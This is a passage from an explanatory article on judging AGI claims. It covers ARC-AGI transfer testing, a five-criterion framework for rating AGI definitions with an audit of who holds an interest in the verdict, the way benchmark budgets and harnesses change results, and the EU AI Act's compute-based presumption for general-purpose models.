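The same games are, by design, a poor test of transfer. The designers checked whether one program could solve two games while being less than half as long as two separate programs, and if it could, they considered the games too similar. A good test of adaptation removes most of what a system could carry from one game to the next, so testers need a different test for transfer.

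Goertzel told Musser that Astra works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is one user's impression, and it sets a demanding standard, since a system that could do everything Goertzel can do would be very general.

### Judging a claim by declared criteria

A proposal from June 2026 would make people declare what they mean before arguing about whether AGI has arrived. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

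- whether competent evaluators could agree on the result of a test
- whether the definition requires breadth across areas fixed in advance
- whether it states if the system must set its own goals
- whether it specifies the standard of comparison, such as which humans
- whether the rule keeps its meaning over time.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a positive verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. The ratings are not combined into a total score because that would hide the disagreements they are meant to reveal.

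Aguilera Briones tries this on a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On the evidence of 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on performance at chosen tasks. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the ten-domain profile and Chollet's account. Under definitions based on economic work, it couldn't be settled because there wasn't enough evidence about how much labour the systems could replace. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and no one has yet tested whether other people would give the same ratings. The verdict on Chollet's account also relied on old evidence, a competition entry that scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 long before Astra's results.

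Brockman's and Huang's statements would score poorly on all five criteria because they contain no definition to rate. The audit would record that Brockman is president of the company that made the model and that Huang sells the chips such models run on. These interests are a reason to want an independent certifier, although, as Aguilera Briones says of interested parties in general, they don't make the speakers wrong.

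The framework has no criterion for budgets. It rates Chollet's approach highly on the first criterion because a concrete benchmark exists. Yet the benchmark paper counts a system as beating ARC-AGI-3 if it matches human efficiency, averaged across the private games, and Astra comes within a tenth of a point of 100% with one harness but falls far short with the other. Competent evaluators could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about the verdict. Adding a sixth criterion that requires the definition to fix the budget, the harness and the number of attempts would solve this. Majumdar's notation already includes a budget, which makes it the better template on this point.

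### How EU law identifies generality

Some decisions have to be made before anyone has fully tested all five parts. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document how they trained them, among other duties. The Act defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it doesn't list the tasks or set a pass mark. One of its recitals, the explanatory statements at the beginning of the law, suggests that a model qualifies if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, for example by predicting missing words.

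The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a more practical test. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each training token, or piece of text. On that estimate, a model with one billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 70 billion parameters after about 240 billion.

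The legal question is about breadth, and the threshold is only a convenient indication of it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model that only transcribes speech uses ten times the threshold amount of compute and still doesn't count as general-purpose, because it does a narrow set of tasks. A model below the threshold can count if it is broad.

This is reasonable because companies need to know in advance whether the law applies to them. They can estimate their training compute before they finish a model, while test results come later and depend on the tester's choices. The presumption also works fairly well for models that learn from varied text, since training on more of it usually improves performance in many subjects.

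Training compute is a much poorer guide to the other parts. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, for example, transfer depended on the training method, which a count of training operations doesn't measure. The count also leaves out the compute a model uses when people run it and what it can remember between steps. Astra's training compute was the same in the runs that scored 62.7% and 99.9%.
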